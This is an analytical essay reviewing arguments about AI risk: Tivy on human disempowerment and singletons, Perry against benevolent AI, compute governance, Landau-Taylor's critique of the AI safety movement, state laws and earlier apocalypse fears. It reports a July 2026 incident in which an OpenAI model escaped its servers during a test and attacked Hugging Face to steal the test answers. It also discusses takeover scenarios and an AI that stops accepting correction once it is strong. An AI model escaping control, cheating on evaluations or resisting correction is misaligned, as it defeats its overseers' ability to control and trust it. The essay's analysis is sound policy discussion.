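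The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing control to dying out. Tivy claims that classes without power always get phased out, and that an automated industry would have no need to keep the environment fit for people. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* thinks the default is more or less a future in which people get less than 1% of the world's income but live well, rather than one in which they are poor and oppressed. This is arithmetically possible, since if the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything people earn today. History doesn't clearly support Tivy's claim about classes without power, since several European royal families lost their power long ago and are still rich, although revolutionaries shot the Romanovs. Their fates depended largely on what the new rulers wanted. Extinction is therefore a real possibility,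 but its likelihood depends on the machines' goals, and so on alignment.

### Two arguments against alignment

Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, argues in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023) that trying to build a benevolent AI is a mistake from the start. She says the project hands a machine decisions that belong to people, because its supporters fear that humans are too stupid, evil or insane to make them. She expects any project based on that fear to reduce human agency, even if no one ever builds AGI. She already sees this in small ways, such as when a driver has to wait behind a self-driving car that is too cautious to turn right at a red light.

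Perry also denies that there is a fixed set of human values to give a machine. What people say they value depends on their upbringing, their surroundings and sometimes trauma. She imagines someone who unconsciously tries to win their parents' love by repeatedly seeking out harsh, judgemental friends. Asked about their values, this person might say that they want to feel safe and loved. That would sound admirable, but acting on their idea of love would keep hurting them.

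She would rather build AI that helps people understand themselves. Her example is a chatbot for a man called Jimmy, who comes home miserable because a girl did not laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks him to describe five or six other times he felt the same way and what they had in common. He gradually learns to see his feeling that he is not worth people's time as a habit of mind rather than a fact. The chatbot has no goal for his life and gives no advice.

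Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues share part of her complaint in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, which points out that work on alignment has often focused on a single agent or treated humanity as a monolith. But Jimmy's chatbot needs alignment too, because someone has to make sure that it asks useful questions and does not flatter him to keep him talking. Perry admits that its trainers' influence would be significant. A user of the forum LessWrong called the gears to ascension (2023) shared the essay under a title that changed "Benevolent" to "Benevolent [ie, Ruler]", which describes her target more accurately. She makes a good case against an AI that rules people for their own good, but a much weaker one against an AI that does what they ask.

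Tivy's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) is about the most extreme kind of ruler, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "singleton". One example would be a world government, run by a parliament or a machine, that commanded every army and could stop any rival from forming. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* notes that a singleton could be good or bad. Tivy takes his example from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in 2019 that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". The idea is that an AI could spread copies of itself through space at nearly the speed of light and impose its values wherever it went, which could include paying Altman's investors forever.

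According to Tivy, the original plan for alignment was to build a good singleton. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he considers arguably the most important thinker in AI safety, wanted the first self-improving AI to take over the world, stop anyone else's dangerous AI and look after people. This would require the AI to keep the same values and remain a single agent indefinitely, and Tivy thinks both are impossible.

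He argues that values rest on assumptions about the world, and that pursuing them successfully changes the world. The American idea of liberty may have been clear in the eighteenth century, but he thinks its success has made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful. In his view, rapid progress would do the same to any values programmers gave a machine.

In his argument about unity, Tivy compares a mind to a state. Anything that governs the world needs specialised parts, as a state needs an army and intelligence agencies, and each part develops its own interests. An outside enemy can force the parts to cooperate, but a singleton has no outside enemy, so Tivy expects its parts to compete and sometimes go to war. War then destroys any values that do not help them win.

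Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to design agents that could prove they would keep their values and cooperate with copies of themselves. Tivy says the work ran into the limits of formal logic. Gödel showed, for example, that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons within such a system therefore cannot fully certify its own reasoning, so it is hard for it to prove that an improved version of itself will be trustworthy. Tivy thinks this suggests that stable agency may be mathematically impossible.

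That does not follow, because a thing can be stable without anyone being able to prove it. Tivy had made much the same point four months earlier, when he argued that limits on exact computation do not rule out an intelligence that works well on average. By the same reasoning, an AI might keep its values well enough without a proof. He could answer that a permanent singleton needs values that stay stable forever, and "well enough" will not last that long. That is a good reply about singletons, but it does not show that nobody can align an AI for the next fifty years.

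People could also aim for something more modest than installing values, such as an AI that tries to do what its operator intends and accepts correction when it gets this wrong. Nobody would then have to list human values or fix them in advance, and operators could change their instructions when they changed their minds. This answers Perry's point about unstable values and much of her worry about agency, since people would still make the decisions. It also fits *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, which compares expecting a single solution to alignment with expecting a paper on how to achieve "Permanent Marital Bliss", since alignment, like a marriage, would need continual work.

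Following intent has its own problems. An obedient AI would serve a tyrant as readily as anyone else, and it would have to keep accepting correction even when it was strong enough to refuse. Even Tivy, who calls alignment impossible, thinks engineers should keep trying to make AI more careful and more "corrigible", or open to correction. By "impossible" he means that control cannot be guaranteed to last.

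Tivy's August and December essays make consistent predictions. The August argument never depended on a single dominant AI, because many competing machines could push people aside just as easily. In December he still expected AGI to cause human extinction if it worked, but his attitude to that outcome had changed. In August he presented a choice between replacing humanity and stopping AGI to preserve it. By December he suggested that the natural process that produced us might be good, in which case we would have less to fear from whatever replaced us. He still wanted to slow the growth of computing power, but mainly to make the change less abrupt. A permanent ban would need an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere, and by his own argument such an authority would eventually fall apart. Both essays support delay, but the December essay gives much less reason to stop AGI altogether.

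### What is left for people

Tivy had already asked what people should do if they cannot prevent any of this. *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) is his answer to Nick Land, an English philosopher whom many call the father of accelerationism, the movement to speed up technological change. Land thinks capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence. Markets, corporate plans and engineering methods process information and favour whatever makes capital grow, and they depend on human brains only for now. In the process, tools that people made for their own purposes start to determine those purposes. In 1994 Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near future".

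Tivy grants Land almost all of this, but does not think it gives people a reason to surrender. Land believes that progress comes from competition, and Tivy argues that small agents who look after their own interests compete best, while people who devote their lives to the arrival of AI, or to preventing it, compete badly. He had met many young people who were forgoing a family to work on technological growth or alignment. He describes asking himself how he would design an operating system for a killer superintelligence. He imagined something fast and powerful that did not protect its user from mistakes, and realised that he wanted it for himself. His advice is to become that kind of agent, "even if only in your own small domain".

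This is decent advice for someone paralysed by fear of AI. It is a weak answer to Land, because Tivy concedes the main point in dispute, whether people can change where the process is going. The advice could also make things worse, since the head of an AI company who pursues a private ambition without worrying about the consequences for the world is doing just what Tivy recommends. Tivy accepts that this might lead to extinction and calls it "part of the game", but most of the people who would die did not agree to take that risk.

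Avital Balwit asks a more ordinary question, whether people can be happy without jobs. She was 25 and chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when Palladium published *My Last Five Years of Work* (2024). The original title was *My last three years of work*, which implied that her work would end by May 2027. Royle (2024), in *25-year-old Anthropic employee says she may only have 3 years left*, quotes her prediction that AI will do anything a remote worker can do, and do it better. To take a job, AI only has to outperform whoever would otherwise have done the work, not the best person in the field. Balwit's own example is writing. According to the profile *Avital Balwit*, she could write 2,000 words an hour, and she now compares that skill to cutting blocks of ice from a frozen pond.

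Her evidence comes from history and from psychological research on unemployment. Her main finding, according to Best of AI's summary (2024), is that the psychological effects of losing a job depend heavily on the circumstances and the support people have. She thinks that people could flourish without work if they had material security, felt no shame about being unemployed and learned to enjoy doing things badly. The point about shame is convincing, because someone who loses a job today usually loses income and status while the neighbours keep theirs. Much of the humiliation might disappear if nearly everyone stopped working at once. But research on unemployed people in societies where most adults work cannot show what would happen if almost nobody did.

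Material security is the harder condition to meet, because somebody would have to keep supporting billions of people whose work was no longer needed. Tivy's August essay gives a reason to doubt that this support would last. People whose labour is worth nothing cannot strike, and they would have little else to bargain with if the payments stopped.

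## Does the AI safety movement defeat its own purpose?

### Regulating computing power

In Palladium's *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'* (2019), Tivy asked Jaan Tallinn whether governments could control AI as they control nuclear weapons or dangerous chemicals. Tallinn answered that they could control at least one ingredient, large concentrations of compute, because these are hard to hide. Although it is difficult to tell what a computer is running, satellites and other monitoring can detect the number of processors in a cluster and the electricity they draw. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, an interview with a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly argues that advanced chips are easier to control than algorithms and data, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects.

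Tallinn also thought that compute affected how soon AGI would arrive. A researcher at DeepMind, the London AI lab, had once told him that AGI felt at least 300 years away because experiments took a week to run, but the researcher no longer thought so. Tallinn joked that humanity's remaining lifetime might be better measured in processor cycles than in years, so that every new processor shortened it.

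Tallinn wanted governments to prepare to treat compute like nuclear material if things started to get out of hand, but he did not want them to regulate it yet. His median date for AGI was in the 2040s, though he put the chance of its arriving within ten years above 1%. If it came that soon, he thought it was pretty much hopeless to get governments ready in time. When Tivy suggested that the state might have to take charge, as it had with the Manhattan Project, Tallinn agreed only "to the degree that you trust government entities".

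Lawmakers have since used compute in a milder way, to decide which models their rules cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law requires developers of such models to be more open about them, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It does not limit how much compute a company may own or use.

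Even this modest use of compute now has problems. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If he counted operations as the law does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not legally frontier models.

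The cause is better algorithms, the part of AI that Tallinn thought was very hard to regulate. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more ordinary computing. It could instead regulate companies by revenue, but that would miss a small lab that found a method that needs little computing power. Tallinn's idea still has some merit, because Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It may work better as a limit on a lab's total computing power than as a test for each model.

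### The case against the doomers

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in detail that campaigners like Tallinn have made the danger they fear more likely. Seven months earlier, Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had accused them of accelerating AI. Landau-Taylor knew the people involved because he was a community organiser among the Rationalists from about 2012 to 2016. The Rationalists are a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think more clearly. They overlap with the effective altruists, who try to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. Concern about extinction from AI took its present form in these two groups.

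According to Landau-Taylor, the doomers spent two decades spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. They meant this as a warning, but some ambitious people took it as a reason to build superintelligence and founded AI labs. The doomers are now telling governments the same thing, and he expects governments to react as the founders did.

He gives detailed evidence about the labs. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce AI risks, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants, got a seat on OpenAI's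 board. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing concerns about alignment. They soon received $500 million from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's company. Bankman-Fried was then the second-largest effective altruist donor and was later arrested for fraud. From 2015, effective altruists also invited the heads of AI labs to recruit at their conferences.

Landau-Taylor adds that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading Rationalists, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute, why their campaign would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. Both agreed that this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

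Tallinn is a good test of the charge because he wanted governments to prepare limits on compute but had also helped to fund one of the labs that might need limiting. Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* (2020) lists him as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a former "investor director" of DeepMind, and Landau-Taylor calls him a critical early investor in the company. In return, by Tallinn's account in 2019, humanity got a lab with very competent safety staff, but DeepMind had added them later, and it was not clear how well the company would use them. He thought OpenAI was better placed because its founders had cared about safety from the start. Google Brain, a rival lab with no such origins, had no safety researchers.

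This suggests that early supporters can shape a lab's culture, but it does not show that they can control the lab. In 2023 OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever took part, as did Helen Toner, an effective altruist who had taken Karnofsky's seat.

Some of the movement's defenders think AI would have advanced about as fast without it. They argue that many people were chasing the same opportunities, and that someone who introduces founders to funders only speeds things up slightly. Others reply that if companies such as Microsoft and Facebook had led the way, they might not have focused on large language models at all, given their incentives.

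Whether OpenAI brought AGI closer depends largely on what was holding AI back. If it was hardware, OpenAI could not have brought AGI much closer, but it could have produced the models leading up to it sooner, which gave safety researchers something to study and everyone else more warning. If it was ideas, OpenAI's bet on scaling up language models brought AGI itself forward. Kaplan writes that algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, which supports Landau-Taylor's argument. But better hardware also makes ideas easier to find and test, as Tallinn's friend at DeepMind discovered. The movement probably did bring today's AI forward, though nobody can say by how much.

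### One movement, and what delay is for

Another reply is that there is no single movement with one plan. Many of the policy groups that Landau-Taylor names want more openness from labs, more money for safety research and groundwork for international agreements. These could be useful however fast AI develops, and slowing it down is not the groups' main aim. Landau-Taylor partly concedes that there is no single plan. He notes that some doomers want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China. He also notes that some want laws that set safety benchmarks, while others call such benchmarks "safetywashing".

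Some members of the AI safety movement supported labs because they wanted careful people to reach the frontier first, while others wanted nobody to reach it, so it is odd to talk as if the movement had a single purpose. But this disagreement does not answer the main charge. If talk of superintelligence attracts people who want to build it, it will do so whether or not the speakers agree about policy.

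Landau-Taylor is less convincing about delay. He thinks American institutions are in decline, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government to handle AGI. In his view, an Eisenhower administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than an Obama administration, and Obama's better than Biden's. If he believed AGI was coming during the present decline, he would want it sooner, but he does not believe this, because he thinks nobody has a sound method of predicting when it will come.

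Most people who want to slow AI progress want the time for technical research on alignment. Research results accumulate, so ten more years of them could help even if Congress got worse every year. Not everyone who makes this point expects the extra time to be enough, and at least one doubts that a hundred years would be. Slower progress would also give people more time to learn from accidents and fix their causes. If AI is dangerous, it will probably do some limited damage before it can do anything worse.

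One such warning has already occurred. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers (Wakefield, 2026, *Frontier Panic*). Days later, employees of every major lab signed a letter asking for time to deal with emerging risks. Going slower can produce more care by giving labs time to find out how a model escaped before they build a stronger one. Landau-Taylor had written that supporters of delay, apart from Yudkowsky, could not name any such mechanism.

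People also don't need to know exactly when AGI will arrive to prepare for it, just as it would make sense to build defences against asteroids without knowing when the next one will hit. METR's measurements of model progress now give more reason to expect AGI soon than Landau-Taylor allowed in January 2025.

He would instead repair institutions in general. He wants officials who understand the fields they regulate, universities without rampant fraud, and technology companies run by engineers who know their own production process. All of this would be worth having even if AGI never came. But it is slow work, and Tallinn had already seen the difficulty in 2019, when he said that gradual reform made sense if there were fifty or seventy years to go.

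Landau-Taylor has some respect for the logic of a more extreme plan, but doesn't expect it to work. Yudkowsky would stop AI research until scientists had found a way to make people much more intelligent, and then let those people solve alignment. Landau-Taylor estimates that even on very optimistic assumptions this would take fifty years, 25 to develop the technology and 25 for the children to grow up. Governments would have to enforce the ban everywhere. As algorithms improved, governments could safely leave less and less compute in private hands, so they would need ever more surveillance. This is a serious objection to any permanent limit on compute, including a tougher version of Tallinn's, but a much weaker objection to a pause of a year or two.

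### What governments did

Landau-Taylor predicted that if activists persuaded the American government that AI was too important and dangerous to leave to private companies, the government would organise the research itself rather than regulate AI to a halt. He thought it would most likely do this through the military and with the same researchers.

Some later events look like this. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the three executive orders that formalised the July 2025 action plan, and a deal letting the military use Musk's chatbot Grok on classified systems despite government concerns about its security. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy followed in January 2026. But the government has mostly been a customer, and the leading labs are still private companies that do the research themselves.

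It is also doubtful that the doomers caused any of this. Washington wanted powerful AI for other reasons, such as the fear of China that Werner describes and the obvious success of the products. An administration that wanted to go faster did not need the doomers to tell it about superintelligence.

States have passed AI safety laws, and members of Congress have proposed stronger ones. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

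| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
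| FRONTIER Act | Federal proposal | A federal regulator, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal proposal | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The state laws show that a worried government can do something other than join the race. But they do little to slow AI down, since a company can publish its safety framework and carry on. The three federal proposals go much further and would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. So far, the federal government has acted to speed AI up and only talked about restraining it. That is closer to what Landau-Taylor predicted than to what the campaigners hoped for, though his explanation is probably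 wrong.

Some of his critics also question whether government control would be as bad as he supposes. They argue that soldiers and officials are used to thinking about enemies and are less inclined than start-ups to move fast and break things. On this view, the movement's real mistake was to spend its early years warning Silicon Valley instead of Washington.

### AI and earlier apocalypses

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, Landau-Taylor turns from the movement's strategy to the fear behind it, asking why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. He finds no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution. Some intellectuals worried in the 1860s that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice.

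After the First World War, people correctly predicted that weapons would keep getting more destructive, and many concluded that they would eventually end civilisation. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through attacks from the air. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people. Landau-Taylor estimates that this is about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets.

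People have since expected the world to end through nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. Landau-Taylor thinks these fears all follow much the same course. Thinkers describe, usually correctly, something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then sketch how it could happen within a decade or two, with careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists leave out the caveats. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

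He believes the mistake is usually the jump from "possible" to "soon", and he sees it in AI too. One of his examples is Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 report on when AI would transform the world. To simplify the analysis, the report assumed a route that it called "relatively unrealistic". He also notes that Yudkowsky, who is more careful than many of his followers, refuses to give dates.

Stephanie Wakefield, a geographer, thinks that fear of AI has taken its form from climate fear in particular. The climate scientist Johan Rockström spoke of a "safe operating space for humanity", and in a 2010 talk he compared humanity to a man standing at the edge of Victoria Falls. Wakefield finds the same idea in the term "frontier model". The term used to mean a cutting-edge system, but since about 2023 labs and governments have used it for systems dangerous enough to need special oversight. She argues that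 in both cases experts say catastrophe lies beyond some threshold and claim the authority to keep everyone else away from it.

She accepts that AI carries real risks, such as a hack of the Pentagon or a giant breach of privacy. But she thinks the "ultimate apocalypse" for America would be losing the frontier, by which she means the freedom to experiment with a new technology before institutions have decided what it is for. She fears that powerful AI will become a closed corporate service, and that if a surveillance state arrives, it may well be in the name of safety. Landau-Taylor's point about ever-tighter limits on compute gives her argument some support.

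The similarity between warnings about AI and earlier warnings about the climate doesn't show that either is false. Wakefield accuses Anthropic of floating stories about rogue models, as climate campaigners once described disasters that had not happened, yet her essay opens with a model that did break out and attack another company. She also points out that people travel from around the world to see Victoria Falls, but warnings about the drop are still useful to those visitors.

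Landau-Taylor is more careful about what his history can prove. He says each prediction has its own reasoning and people should judge it on its technical merits. He also grants that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and that civilisation must therefore be closer to the danger than it was in 1918.

The record offers little comfort for other reasons too. Only a civilisation that has survived can list its false alarms, so the absence of true ones is weaker evidence than it seems about how large the risks were. Some of the dangers also went away because people acted on them. By Landau-Taylor's own account, most rich countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

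His history does show that people readily believe stories about technological doom. If they would believe such a story whether or not it was true, its popularity is not evidence either way. Most of the earlier fears were also about what people would do with their weapons and factories, while the fear of AI is about machines that might pursue goals of their own. London's survival of the bombers Baldwin warned about has no bearing on whether anyone can control such machines.
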